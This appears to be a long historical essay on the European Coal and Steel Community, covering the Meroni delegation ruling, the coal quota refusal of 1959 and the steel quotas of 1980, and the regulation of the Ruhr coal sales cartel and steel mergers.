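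Meroni's real objection was to the general decisions that had set up the scheme, but the one-month limit for challenging them had long passed. The Court still let it dispute their legality as part of its case against the individual demands, although the treaty expressly provided for this only in appeals against fines and other penalties. Lagrange counts the ruling among those in which the judges interpreted the treaty in favour of individuals.

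On 13 June 1958 the Court annulled both demands. It held that the High Authority could not delegate wider powers than it had itself. Because the High Authority had to give reasons and answer to the Court, any private body to which it delegated work had to do the same. The judges then went beyond the arguments of Meroni and the Advocate General and asked whether the High Authority could delegate to private bodies at all. They allowed it to delegate only clearly defined executive tasks that a court could check against objective standards, and not the discretion to make real policy choices.

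On this reasoning, a private office could multiply a firm's scrap purchases by a rate the High Authority had fixed, but it could not decide how to set that rate, because the choice determined how the burden was divided among firms. The Court described the treaty's "balance of powers" between the institutions as a guarantee for the firms subject to them. That guarantee would be worthless if someone outside the institutions made the decisions.

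The Meroni judgment made it harder for the High Authority to follow Article 5, which required the Community to use as little administrative machinery as possible and to work closely with the interested parties. Employing the industry's own bodies had done both. The High Authority now had to make the difficult choices itself, and would presumably need more staff to do so.

European law still uses the principle. According to EUR-Lex's *Institutional balance*, an entry in the European Union's official glossary, the rule that no institution may encroach on another's powers comes from Meroni. Britain relied on the judgment when it challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall). In 2014 the Court confirmed that Meroni still applied, but found that the law limited the agency's discretion enough to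 comply with it.

### Legitimate or disabled?

Lagrange argued that governments gave up powers to the High Authority and agreed to obey it only because the checks guaranteed to them and their citizens that it would keep to the rules they had accepted. The behaviour of firms gives this some support. Meroni was among the ten most active litigants before the Court between 1954 and 1978, and its lawyer represented Italian coal and steel companies in more than sixty cases. Companies would be unlikely to spend so much on litigation if they thought the Court was a sham, though they may simply have wanted to avoid paying for scrap.

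Alter and Steinberg take the opposite view, calling the Community "mainly a paper tiger". They write that governments blocked the High Authority's attempts to remove trade barriers, and that the French government went on controlling steel prices in breach of the treaty. The treaty's procedures help explain how governments could do this. The Court annulled the price margin within a year of its adoption. A government in default could count on a hearing, a deadline, an appeal, a vote among the member governments' ministers and another appeal before it suffered any penalty.

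The treaty's rules were also enforced against governments, not only against the High Authority. Lagrange describes several successful uses of Article 88 against governments, and says that judgments of May 1960 did much to settle a serious dispute over German rail rates that Lorraine's steelmakers considered discriminatory. The Court did not always read the High Authority's powers narrowly. *Judgment of the Court, Fédération Charbonnière de Belgique/High Authority* (1956), a Belgian coal case, gave it some freedom to choose the measures needed to reach the treaty's objectives.

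The High Authority was also weak where nobody was checking it. No minister had stopped it from fining steelmakers over their price lists or setting the levy alone. Alter and Steinberg themselves point to causes largely unrelated to its institutions: coking coal became plentiful, the treaty did not cover exchange rates or cheap state loans, and governments did not much want their steel industries to compete.

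Judicial review deprived the High Authority of some convenient arrangements but left its main powers intact. The need for the Council's assent was a more serious restriction, since without it the High Authority could not impose quotas in a slump, however strong its economic case. The negotiators probably could not have left this check out. The Dutch had asked for ministers to have wider powers than the Council received, and they might well have rejected a treaty that gave ministers no role.

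## Emergency production quotas: refused in 1959, imposed in 1980

Article 58 of the treaty allowed the High Authority to limit coal and steel production only in a "manifest crisis", but it set no threshold for unsold stocks, prices or lost jobs that would define one. The High Authority and the ministers on the Council therefore had to judge each slump for themselves. The ministers refused quotas for coal in May 1959 but accepted them for steel in October 1980.

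### Too much coal

The glut followed the Suez crisis of 1956, which disrupted oil deliveries to Europe and led governments to look for other sources of energy. Shaev (2021), in *Coal and common market*, recounts that the Community's members, with the High Authority's encouragement, built up huge coal stocks and signed long-term contracts for American coal when shipping was expensive. René Mayer, Monnet's successor as president, told a committee of the Assembly that American imports would not become a major problem because freight rates would stay high. Heinrich Deist, a German Social Democrat, correctly predicted that rates would plunge. The High Authority had meanwhile been proposing new pits because it expected demand to exceed production for a long time.

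Cheap American coal arrived just as customers were switching from coal to oil. According to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*, even Ruhr coal, the most competitive in the Community, stayed in storage. In 1957 Deist had forecast that coal's share of the Community's energy would fall from 69 to 49 per cent over twenty years, but it had already fallen to 36 per cent by 1965.

Coal stocks at the pitheads rose from 21.3 million tonnes at the end of August 1958 to 32.5 million a year later, according to the European Community Information Service's *Commission Urges New Liberal Trade Moves* (1959), an issue of the Community's bulletin. Time's *Old Habits*, published shortly before the Council's decision, put the surplus at more than 14 million tons in the Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium. Belgium mined far less coal than the Ruhr, so its surplus was a much heavier burden. German mines had laid off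 20,000 men.

### What the High Authority proposed

In the autumn of 1958 the High Authority tried voluntary measures, encouraging subsidies for stockpiling, greater use of Community coal and limits on imports. By early 1959 these had failed, and Paul Finet, now president, announced that he would propose declaring a manifest crisis. Albert Coppé, another member, told the Assembly's committee that Europe faced its worst structural coal crisis in a hundred years, on top of an ordinary downturn.

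The ECSC High Authority's *Programme d'action sur le marché charbonnier transmis par la Haute Autorité* (1959), sent to the ministers on 18 April, started with coal imports from outside the Community. It used 1954 as its base year because that was the only recent year in which imports had matched needs, and it allowed each country about a quarter more than it had imported then.

| | Imports, 1954 | Imports, 1958 | Proposed yearly ceiling |
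|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 3.88 | 12.89 | 4.85 |
| France | 2.22 | 4.89 | 2.78 |
| Italy | 4.84 | 7.54 | 6.05 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 0.85 | 2.32 | 1.07 |
| Netherlands | 2.13 | 4.00 | 2.66 |
| All six | 13.92 | 31.64 | 17.40 |

To limit production, the April plan used the milder tool in Article 58, a charge on excess tonnage. Each firm's reference level was the average of its 1958 production and sales, so a mine that produced a million tonnes and sold 900,000 would have a reference of 950,000. The High Authority explained that a reference based on sales alone would make unsold coal lead directly to unemployment, while one based on output alone would treat a mine that had sold its coal no better than one that had stockpiled it. Firms would pay up to 5 dollars a tonne for adding too much to their stocks or producing too far above the reference.

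The final version, in the ECSC High Authority's *Propositions de mise en oeuvre des articles 58, 74 et 95* (1959), was simpler and would run for only six months from 1 June. It would cap each firm's sales, whether the coal came from current output or old stocks, and fine the firm 5 dollars for each tonne above the cap. A mine could still dig more if it kept the extra coal. The caps were based on production forecasts for 1959 totalling 242.4 million tonnes for the six countries, only about 2 per cent less than they had been mining when the slump began. Imports, by contrast, would fall by 45 per cent from their 1958 level. The plan would therefore mainly restrict foreign coal, with quotas to stop Community mines from competing for the customers that foreign suppliers lost.

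### The vote of 14 May 1959

Ten days before the vote, the ministers met privately to look for a compromise. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French industry minister, who was chairing the Council, proposed on his own behalf that the High Authority rely on production forecasts for each country instead of setting quotas for individual firms (Jeanneney, 1959, *Suggestions faites par Jean-Marcel Jeanneney*). It would impose fines only if output exceeded a forecast by more than 2 per cent.

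The German representative would also accept the High Authority's tonnages if producers only had to declare that they would respect them. According to the ECSC High Authority's *Considérations formulées par le représentant allemand* (1959), he argued that French and Dutch output already roughly matched the proposed figures, that German output would probably be lower, and that only Belgium needed special measures to cut production. He also objected that quotas would hold back efficient mines trying to become more competitive. By then the governments disagreed less about how much coal to mine than about whether the High Authority should be able to make each firm comply.

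The Council met in closed session in Strasbourg on 14 May. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, a report for Le Monde, writes that France, West Germany and Italy voted against the High Authority's plan, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it. The Luxembourg minister at first agreed only conditionally, and gave a firm answer after Jeanneney pressed him several times.

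CVCE instead reports that all six governments opposed direct intervention and that the Benelux countries and Italy were divided over the quota system. Le Monde's account is more convincing because it was written the next day and records how individual ministers behaved. Time's *The Quiet Revolution* (1959) names the same three opponents. Alter and Steinberg do too, but they rely on the Le Monde article. Luxembourg's hesitation may explain part of the discrepancy, since a government could dislike the plan and still vote for it.

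Under the treaty's rule on assent, a tied vote could pass the measure only if both large producers, France and West Germany, were among the three in favour, and neither was. If either had changed sides, the measure would have passed with four votes, including a large producer's, as Le Monde noted in a footnote. Italy's vote made no difference, since France and West Germany could block the plan together.

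Each opponent had practical reasons:

- **West Germany** already had protection. On the High Authority's recommendation, it let in 5 million tonnes of outside coal duty-free and charged 20 marks a tonne on the rest. Ludwig Erhard, its economics minister, disliked production controls in any case.
- **France** was reluctant to close French pits for the sake of Belgian ones. Time reported French hints that they might disobey an order to cut output, which would amount to "exporting unemployment into France".
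- **Italy** expected to mine only 0.8 million tonnes in 1959 and wanted to go on buying cheap American coal. The plan offered it higher fuel costs and almost nothing in return.

Jeanneney told journalists that most ministers did not think the crisis was widespread and expected the market to improve soon. He called the plan too *dirigiste* (centrally directed) and said a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms. Each government could still limit imports on its own. French politics probably mattered too, since de Gaulle had returned to power in 1958 and opposed supranational government in principle. But Jeanneney did not object to every use of the High Authority's powers, since his own compromise would have let it fine mines under Article 58.

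### Help for Belgium

The Belgian economics minister had warned that Belgium would cut its coal market off from the Community if the Council decided nothing. That evening the ministers agreed on aid. The German delegation had brought its own proposal, *Proposition de compromis déposée par le représentant du gouvernement fédéral allemand* (ECSC High Authority, 1959), which combined subsidies and payments to miners with a demand that Belgium produce within a month a plan to close pits with no prospect of profit.

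The High Authority's package raised the fund for miners on short time from $2 million to $5 million, enough to pay them an extra 20 per cent of their previous wages until September. Belgian mines would cut their prices to compete with other coalfields, and the Belgian government could cover the loss. The High Authority would pay part of the wage bill at pits that closed gradually. The ministers rejected its request to keep subsidising Belgian stockpiles.

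On 31 July the Council approved a longer programme. According to the Community's bulletin, Belgium would cut its mining capacity by 5.5 million tonnes to 23.4 million by 1962. Ten pits would close in 1959. In the Borinage, a poor mining district in the south, nine of the fourteen pits would close within three years. For 1959 the High Authority authorised Belgian government subsidies of 926 million francs, about 18.5 million dollars. Pits that could already compete received nothing, and pits due to close lost their subsidy when closure began.

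The programme would put 27,000 miners out of work. About 17,500 of them needed new aid, and the High Authority set aside 11.5 million dollars for it. The aid usually topped up a jobless miner's income to his full former earnings for four months, then to 80 per cent for four months and 60 per cent for another four. It also paid for moving house and retraining.

The ministers made it a condition that the High Authority would pay its share only if the closures happened by the promised date. Until then, the Belgian government had to advance the money. Belgian mine owners had received five years of support from the other coalfields during the transition period and had failed to reorganise. Paying only after the closures gave Belgium a stronger reason to carry them out.

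Even so, in September the Belgian government published two decrees that appeared to break the treaty flagrantly. One required importers of Dutch coal to submit their plans for approval, and the other banned coal exports to Germany. The High Authority asked for an explanation and accepted Belgium's assurances that the first was only a statistical check and that nobody had enforced the second. It also received many complaints that Belgian officials were delaying licences for coal from other Community countries.

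### Would the coal quotas have changed much?

Output fell even without quotas. The six countries mined 174.1 million tonnes of coal in the first nine months of 1959, a rate of about 232 million a year, which was 10 million below the forecasts on which the High Authority had based its proposed ceilings. The German representative had been right that the market would reduce output, but much of the burden fell on miners, whose short-time working accounted for 9.7 million tonnes of lost production between January and August.

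Stocks also almost stopped growing, rising by only 42,000 tonnes in August 1959, compared with more than a million in August 1958. Jeanneney's forecast of an improvement therefore looked reasonable for a few months. But 32.5 million tonnes still lay at the pitheads, and the industry kept shrinking. According to the ECSC High Authority's *Dixième rapport général sur l'activité de la Communauté* (1962), nearly 100 pits closed between early 1958 and early 1962, and the number of underground workers fell by 136,300, or 22 per cent. Although output per shift rose by almost 30 per cent, the High Authority concluded that the situation had not fundamentally improved.

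The refusal damaged the High Authority's standing more than it damaged the mines. Quotas might have spread the losses more evenly between coalfields, and the import ceilings would have given the mines more time, but neither would have made coal cheaper than oil.

### Steel after 1974

The steel crisis came from plants that companies had ordered in the boom years. Norman Tebbit, a British industry minister, told the Commons that firms had invested around 1970 on the assumption that demand would keep growing (Hansard, 1981). Demand stopped growing after 1973, but the new works opened anyway, prices fell, and steelmakers across Europe lost money.

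By then the European Commission held the High Authority's powers, and for almost four years it tried to avoid quotas. In December 1976 it announced that it would monitor the market and oppose investments likely to add to surplus capacity. *EEC Commission Decision no. 962/77/ECSC of 4 May 1977 Fixing Minimum Prices* (1977) set a minimum price for concrete reinforcing bars. From the end of 1977 a broader set of measures, called the Davignon plan after the commissioner in charge, added voluntary limits on each producer's deliveries within the Community. The main foreign suppliers agreed to limit their exports to the Community.

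The voluntary limits depended on each firm trusting its competitors to keep to them. A steelworks has high fixed costs, so each firm gains by selling a little more while the others hold back. In the third quarter of 1980, demand dropped sharply and prices slumped. The Commission asked for tighter limits. Most producers were willing, but some, mainly in Germany and Italy, refused. Tebbit spoke of a breakdown in mutual confidence, and John Cunningham, for the Labour opposition, said that some producers had been cheating.

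The Commission proposed compulsory quotas in early October. According to an Advocate General's opinion at the Court of Justice, it had concluded that only direct and binding limits on production could bring supply back into line with demand. Britain would have preferred a voluntary scheme that worked, but supported the proposal, as did its steel companies and unions. Of the nine member governments, only West Germany's objected, because it thought the scheme interfered too much with the industry. After three Council meetings and some concessions, all nine agreed on 30 October. The other governments chose to bargain with Germany even though they could presumably have outvoted it, since Article 58 did not require unanimity.

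### How a steel quota worked

The quotas applied to every firm that made more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter. Each firm had a limit for its total crude steel and separate limits for four groups of finished products, which together covered most of the steel under the treaty. Smaller firms could produce freely but had to report their output. Firms could exceed the limits for certain alloy steels. A few products, such as steel for making tubes, were exempt, but the Commission still monitored them. The first quotas ran from October 1980 to June 1981.

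The Commission set a firm's quota by taking the firm's best output in the corresponding months of the previous three years and reducing it by a percentage. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes, are for an invented mill.

| | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 30 | 34 | 32 | 34 |
| November | 33 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| December | 28 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Quarter | 91 | 95 | 96 | 99 |

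The mill's reference is 99,000 tonnes, more than it made in any quarter. The Commission aimed to keep the Community's output in the last quarter of 1980 about 14 per cent below that of a year earlier. For this mill that would mean 82,600 tonnes, nearly 17 per cent below the reference. Using the best months favoured firms with erratic production and avoided arguments about which year was normal. It was less helpful to a firm with a new plant that had not yet run at full capacity.

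Inspectors checked the results against other records as well as the firms' own returns. A European Commission decision listed the records that a works had to keep for them, including its log of each batch of molten steel, its daily output per machine, and its invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas and oxygen. A firm that left a batch out of its production figures would have had trouble explaining the electricity used to make it.

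### Fines and lawsuits

The Commission fined firms that exceeded their quotas, although the High Authority had apparently been reluctant to fine firms over price lists in the 1950s. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1983) lists two firms fined for the last quarter of 1980, then four, seven, nine and one for the four quarters of 1981. The last figure may be low because the Commission had not finished its proceedings. So few fines across the whole Community suggest either that most firms complied or that inspectors missed some of the overproduction.

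Because every firm received its own quota, each could challenge it in court. The German steelmaker Krupp was among the first to do so. In another case before the Court of Justice, a firm disputed that there was a manifest crisis and argued that the quotas were disproportionate. Producers of reinforcing bars could point out that conditions in their market differed from those in steel as a whole.

Other disputes concerned how quotas were calculated. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (Reischl, 1981) dealt with a complaint by the British firm Alpha Steel about a quota based on a reference figure of 80,803 tonnes. The company had received the decision on 9 April 1981, nine days into the quarter it covered. A late quota is a burden on a steelworks, which has to buy materials and accept orders in advance. None of these lawsuits ended the quota system, which the Council kept extending.

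### Closures, jobs and the end of the quotas

A quota limits a firm's steel output but not its capacity. Italy's figures in Hansard (1982) show the difference. Between 1978 and 1980, under the looser measures, capacity rose by 10.4 per cent and output by 9.1 per cent. From 1980 to 1981, the first full year of compulsory quotas, output fell by 6.6 per cent, but capacity still grew by 1 per cent. Weak demand would have reduced output anyway, so the quotas do not explain the whole fall.

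According to Hansard (1981), ministers provisionally agreed in June 1981 to phase out state aid that broke the treaty and to allow it in the meantime only in return for cuts in capacity. They also agreed to continue compulsory quotas for reinforcing and merchant bars. The quotas kept prices from collapsing while plants closed, and the aid rules gave governments a reason to close them.

Steel towns such as Consett and Shotton in Britain were already losing their works. In January 1981 Cunningham cited a figure of 58,000 redundancies from one Commission document, in a passage about France and Britain, and a warning from another that large-scale redundancies might cause "severe social conflict". The Community and the British government jointly paid income support to redundant steelworkers for up to two and a half years, depending on their age. But in December 1980 the Council refused the Commission's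 request for 112 million units of account (the Community's currency unit) for further social measures. The ministers had rejected quotas in 1959 but agreed to help redundant miners, whereas in 1980 they agreed on quotas first and kept arguing about who should pay for the redundancies.

The Council had originally approved the quotas for nine months. They lasted, in changing forms, until 1988.

### Why the answer changed

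In both years the executive had essentially the same legal power and needed the Council's assent. The Commission had prepared its case more patiently, trying weaker measures for almost four years, while the High Authority had tried voluntary action for only a few months. Shaev also quotes a draft report by the Assembly's committee, which criticised the High Authority for often making no concrete proposals until the last moment. A better-prepared High Authority might have won over Luxembourg sooner, but it would have been less likely to win over France or Germany.

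The coal industry of 1959 and the steel industry of 1980 differed more than the institutions governing them. Coal buyers could switch to oil or American coal, so cutting Community production would only have lost sales unless governments also restricted those alternatives. The production plan therefore became a dispute between countries that mined coal and countries that bought it. Steel had fewer substitutes, and the main foreign suppliers had already agreed to limit their exports, so a common cut in output had a better chance of raising prices.

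The steel crisis of 1980 also spread across borders, because a mill that undercut its rivals could hurt producers in every member state. The coal crisis of 1959 was worst in Belgium, and the other member states could pay to contain it there. Alter and Steinberg argue that governments saw no use for the Community's institutions as long as national policies did not harm neighbouring countries.

Cunningham said that the whole European steel industry was living on open or hidden government support. If a government was covering its steelmakers' losses, each fall in prices raised its costs, so quotas offered its budget some relief. Even a British government committed to free markets accepted them. The main coal producers had no comparable reason to want quotas in 1959.

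The 1959 vote seems to support the claim that a power of this kind works only when the main producers want it used, but the treaty had guaranteed that result by letting France and Germany block quotas together. The 1980 decision counts against the strongest form of the claim. It imposed compulsory limits on West German firms, including some that had refused voluntary ones, even though West Germany was the Community's largest steel producer and its government opposed quotas.

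In 1980, a majority of steel producers wanted to limit output but could not trust the rest to do the same. Compulsory quotas helped this majority by binding the holdouts. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990) notes that Eurofer, the steelmakers' association, played an active part throughout the manifest crisis. In 1959, the High Authority had no such majority among the governments of the coal-producing countries. Belgium wanted its neighbours to limit output, but France and Germany could manage their own surpluses and had little to gain from binding quotas.

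## Private concentration: the Ruhr coal sales cartel

Outside a shortage, the mines' sales offices decided which steelworks received Ruhr coal. If all the mines sold through one office, it could charge French steelworks more than German ones or keep the best coking coal in Germany, and a French buyer would have no other Ruhr mine to turn to. The office would hold much of the power over supply that the Six had tried to place under public control, and no Council or Assembly could question it. The High Authority could cap the office's prices or order deliveries, but only after finding out what the office was doing, and it would be confronting the seller of nearly half the Community's coal, roughly 115 million tonnes a year at the output of the late 1950s.

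A cartel is an agreement between independent firms to limit competition among themselves, such as by fixing prices or sharing out customers. A joint sales agency is an organization that sells competing mines' coal at common prices, so it is usually a cartel. In a merger, firms come under common control and stop being independent. A buyer may notice little difference between a joint agency and a merged company, since both quote a single price, but the treaty's rules were stricter for cartels than for mergers.

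### The tests of Articles 65 and 66

Article 65 prohibited agreements that tended to restrict normal competition, especially by fixing prices, limiting production or investment, or dividing up markets. In the treaty text published by CVCE, the High Authority nonetheless had to authorise joint selling that met three conditions:

- It would substantially improve the production or marketing of the goods.
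- It was essential for that improvement and no more restrictive than necessary.
- It would not give the firms power to influence prices, or to control or limit production or marketing, for an appreciable part of the goods in the common market. Nor could it shield them from effective competition by other firms.

The third condition was the hardest for the Ruhr to meet, because an agency for the whole coalfield would handle an appreciable part of the Community's coal. The High Authority could limit an authorisation's duration, attach conditions to it and revoke it. A prohibited agreement was void, so the parties could not enforce it in court.

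Fines could reach twice the firms' turnover in the goods concerned. In *The Rules of Competition within the European Common Market*, Spaak and Jaeger, who both worked in the High Authority's cartel division, call these the most severe financial penalties in the treaty. A fine that large would presumably have ruined the mines on which the Community depended, so the threat can't have been very credible.

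Under Article 66, firms needed the High Authority's permission before they merged. It had to grant permission unless the merged group could influence prices, restrict production or marketing, or prevent effective competition in a substantial part of the market. It could also refuse if the group would gain an artificially privileged position in access to supplies or customers. If firms merged illegally, it could order them to separate and, if they refused, force a sale of the assets.

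Spaak and Jaeger point out three limits on this control. The High Authority could revoke its approval of a cartel but not of a merger. Article 66 did not apply to groups formed before the treaty. A firm could also become dominant through its own investment without needing approval. Officials had trouble gathering evidence as well, because their powers of investigation covered firms that produced or sold coal and steel but not the factories that used them. A factory that had been overcharged might be the best witness against a cartel, but the High Authority could not compel it to provide information.

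### American drafting and the bargain over Law 27

American officials helped to write both articles, though the United States was not a party to the treaty. Leucht (2008) traces their role in *Transatlantic policy networks and the formation of core Europe*. Monnet called for a ban on cartels in early October 1950. A German draft of 21 October would have required cartels to get authorisation but would not have banned them. Six days later the French delegation proposed an outright ban, along with a ban on mergers that gave a private group more than 20 per cent of the market. The final Article 66 omitted this figure, which left the High Authority much more room for judgement.

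Robert Bowie, the chief lawyer of the American High Commission in Germany, wrote a version of the merger article in November. George Ball, an American lawyer advising the French delegation, also worked on the drafts. Tomlinson, from the American embassy in Paris, wanted no exceptions to the cartel ban and told a German diplomat that "the slightest exception to a comprehensive ban on cartels invites cartels back in". But by 24 November a French draft allowed joint selling under certain conditions. The Ruhr mines would rely on this exception for the next decade.

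Bowie later said that he had drawn on American experience without trying to copy American law. Leucht also finds German ideas in the treaty. It controlled dominance achieved by merger but tolerated dominance achieved by growth, a distinction that American antitrust law did not make.

The German delegation would not accept these articles until the Allies had decided how to apply their own Law 27, which provided for the break-up of Germany's big coal and steel groups. In October 1950 Bowie tried to enforce regulations that required the immediate break-up of six steel corporations. Adenauer threatened to recall his delegation from the treaty talks, and in mid-December the talks stopped.

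On 19 December French and American officials met at Monnet's office to agree on a common position, and decided that Germany's central coal sales office, Deutscher Kohlenverkauf (DKV), had to close. Monnet argued that one member state could not control the distribution of Ruhr coal in a common market. His government, which was used to state control of industry, cared less about this than about German steelworks that owned coal mines. These steelworks could supply themselves with coking coal, whereas their French competitors had to buy theirs from the Ruhr. Historians have mostly described the meeting as an exchange in which France accepted the American position on the DKV and the Americans accepted French concerns about steelworks and mines. Leucht thinks Monnet also used it to move his own government towards the competitive market he wanted.

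John McCloy, the American High Commissioner, then negotiated with Adenauer. In a memorandum of 14 March 1951, five weeks before the treaty was signed, Adenauer accepted the two articles and agreed to divide twelve steel companies into 28. Steelworks could keep mines that met up to 75 per cent of their coal needs. Adenauer and McCloy had also agreed that the DKV would not have to close before 1 October 1952, which gave the mines eighteen months to prepare a replacement.

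### Six agencies, then three

The Allies reorganised Ruhr coal sales in late 1952. Five days before the common market for coal opened in February 1953, the mines set up six "independent joint selling agencies" under an umbrella company, Gemeinschaftsorganisation Ruhrkohle (GEORG). According to Carret, GEORG set prices centrally for the mines, which would have left the six agencies with little independence from one another.

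In July 1953 the High Authority ruled that existing cartels could carry on until it had examined them, provided they applied for authorisation by the end of August. It explained in its first general report that it wanted to avoid drastic measures in a sector that had long been without free competition. GEORG continued to operate for the first three years of the common market, restrained mainly by the High Authority's price ceilings.

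According to a statement in CVCE's archive from shortly before the new arrangement, the High Authority wanted joint selling to restrict competition no more than necessary, but each agency had to be large enough to keep employment steady and balance the different grades of coal. The directors of several large mining companies had worked with the president of GEORG, the cartel being replaced, to draft a proposal within the High Authority's guidelines.

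In February 1956 the High Authority authorised three agencies, called Geitling, Präsident and Mausegatt, and a joint office. An Advocate General at the Court of Justice considered this an implied refusal of GEORG's own application, because the new organisation was very different. It was different on paper, but each agency, if equal in size, would still have represented about a sixth of the Community's coal, more than all of Belgium's mines produced.

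There are good reasons to doubt that the agencies competed. They shared institutions, and they all raised their prices at the same time in the autumn of 1957. Mines in one coalfield have similar wage costs, so they could have raised prices together without colluding. But by February 1959 the High Authority had concluded that its authorisations "had not led to the expected results", and the mines were asking to sell through a single agency again.

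The agencies also had French critics. Michel Debré, a Gaullist member of the Assembly and future prime minister, had been questioning the High Authority about German industrial concentration since 1955. In October 1957 he and a group of socialist members separately demanded exact figures on what it had done about cartels and mergers. The socialists accused the High Authority of following purely capitalist ideas.

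### Who could buy from the agencies

The High Authority also regulated which wholesalers could buy directly from the agencies. Other dealers had to buy from those wholesalers. To qualify, a wholesaler had to sell a minimum tonnage of Community coal, including a minimum in its own sales zone, and buy part of that from the agency it wanted to deal with. Carret gives the thresholds.

| Rules of | Sales in the whole common market | Sales in the wholesaler's zone | Coal from the agency concerned |
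|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 75,000 | 40,000 | 12,500 |
| 1957 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 1959 | No minimum | 20,000 | 6,000 |

A wholesaler called Nold lost its right to buy directly and sued. In March 1959 the Court ruled in its favour, because the High Authority had not explained how the thresholds improved the distribution of coal. The High Authority reissued its latest thresholds with three more pages of reasons. Nold sued again, and so did the agencies, which wanted higher thresholds so that they would deal with fewer wholesalers.

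In July 1960 the Court annulled the rules again. It reasoned that a wholesaler who bought the minimum 6,000 tonnes from one agency would usually have to buy the remaining 14,000 from the other two, so the rules favoured Ruhr coal over coal from elsewhere. Lagrange, the Advocate General, saw no commercial need for a threshold. Some wholesalers who qualified had not asked to buy directly, so he thought the market could determine which wholesalers did.

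The High Authority itself had written the thresholds, which were supposed to make distribution efficient but also helped the agencies limit their customers. The practice continued after the agencies were gone. Under a later set of sales terms in the Lexaris collection, the Ruhr's merged mining company, Ruhrkohle, still required wholesalers to handle at least 6,000 tonnes of coal products for households and small customers.

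### The single agency and the Geitling judgments

A series of lawsuits over the High Authority's decisions are named after the Geitling agency, beginning with the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 20. 3. 1957 — Case 2/56 Geitling v High Authority* (1957). The most important cases concerned the mines' attempt to return to a single agency. The High Authority refused their first request in February 1959 and temporarily renewed its permission for the three agencies. The mines challenged this and lost in February 1960.

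Three months later they tried again. Thirty-eight mining companies and the three agencies formed a new company on 17 May 1960 with the exclusive right to sell the members' coal, except for amounts the members reserved for themselves and local customers. The agreement was to run from July 1960 until the end of March 1963. The High Authority refused permission on 22 June, only a month after receiving the application.

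*Opinion of Mr Roemer — Case 13/60 Geitling v High Authority* (Roemer, 1962) sets out both sides' arguments for the judges. The High Authority accepted that joint selling improved distribution, so the mines met the first condition of Article 65, but it was not satisfied that they needed so complete a cartel to achieve this. It objected mainly that the new company would determine prices for a substantial part of the Community's coal. Ruhr prices influenced those of neighbouring coalfields, and Ruhr mines had rarely cut their prices to match a competitor's. A German duty on imported coal and a tax on fuel oil also protected them. Oil was a poor substitute for coking coal, the grade that French steelworks most needed.

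The mining companies replied that Article 65 was meant to prevent something close to monopoly. They argued that a cartel had power over prices only if it could raise them appreciably without losing much of its market, and that coal mines competing with oil could not do that. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia supported them. But the companies had admitted in their own application that joint selling would bring "the possibility of exercising a limited influence on prices".

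Roemer, the Advocate General, rejected the mines' reading of the article but found the High Authority's decision badly reasoned. The High Authority had counted coal that never reached the market because firms used it in their own plants (about 7.2 million tonnes in 1960/61) or sent it to associated companies. In his view, perhaps its gravest mistake was to judge the cartel by its share of coal sales without allowing for oil, gas and how other countries sold coal. Where the state owned the mines, it usually sold their coal centrally too. German mines could therefore reasonably ask why they had to compete with one another when French mines did not.

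While the High Authority was defending its refusal of a Ruhr-wide cartel in this case, it was also seeking the power to permit one. With the Council, it proposed to amend Article 65 so that it could authorise agreements to help firms adapt to new market conditions, including agreements that covered a whole coalfield. The European Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion upon Amendments to Article 65 of the E.C.S.C. Treaty* (1961) rejected the proposal that December. It held that the text did not define these agreements precisely enough, and that extending the existing power indefinitely would amount to granting a new one.

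On 18 May 1962, in *Case 13/60 Geitling v High Authority*, the Court upheld the refusal against Roemer's advice. Jacques Rueff, the judge who prepared the case, was a French economist who had studied theories of imperfect competition. According to the summary in *Geitling Ruhrkohlen-Verkaufsgesellschaft and Others v ECSC High Authority*, the treaty allowed large production and sales organisations as long as enough competition survived to serve its aims. But a power to determine prices existed if prices differed, or might differ, from what they would have been without that power.

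This was much easier to prove than what the mines had proposed. Suppose mines selling separately would charge 60 marks a tonne and a joint agency could charge 62. Under the Court's definition, the agency would have the power to determine prices, even if competition from oil kept it from charging 70.

### Two agencies, then one company

The judgment did not make the mines compete. As the coal market worsened, the High Authority accepted a compromise. According to Schmitt's *The European Coal and Steel Community* (1964), the settlement announced in January 1963 created two agencies to handle only coal that the producers and their associated industries did not use themselves. This excluded the internal deliveries that Roemer had said the High Authority should not count.

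In 1969 the Commission authorised the merger of most Ruhr mines into one company. Carret finds that by then nobody was calling for competition within the coal industry, because coal had lost its leading place in energy supply. The merger also freed the mines from having to renew their permission for joint selling every few years, since approval of a merger was permanent.

### Steel firms regroup

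The steel companies that the Allies had divided began to recombine in the mid-1950s. By April 1958 the High Authority had authorised thirty mergers in coal and steel, eighteen of them in Germany. Debré complained in 1956 about one of the new groups, Phoenix-Rheinrohr, which had advertised its formation in the newspapers. The High Authority played down the group's importance. It had already told him that it was lenient towards mergers because they saved on investment and made production more efficient.

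There was a fair case for this leniency. A modern steelworks needs a large output to cover its costs, and Alter and Steinberg describe the French government arranging mergers among its own steel firms for this reason. They find that the effort to break up German industry was weakening by 1952 and over by 1958, but that German firms could not dominate the European market. Article 66 also made it difficult to limit the size of German firms alone. It required the High Authority to consider the size of similar firms elsewhere in the Community, so a French merger could help justify a German one.

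The High Authority was firmer about the joint purchase of scrap. In July 1955 it ordered an organisation through which 97 per cent of German steel producers bought scrap to dissolve, because the organisation fixed prices and shared out supplies. The High Authority's own scrap scheme did similar things, though under public supervision.

Old habits also survived among the officials. Kaiser's *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration* traces cartel practices from the 1930s into the Community. Tony Rollman, the High Authority's director for steel in its market division, had worked for the secretariat of the International Steel Cartel in 1935 and 1936. In 1953 a colleague warned Monnet that Rollman did not believe a revolution in the European economy was possible.

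### The case for joint selling

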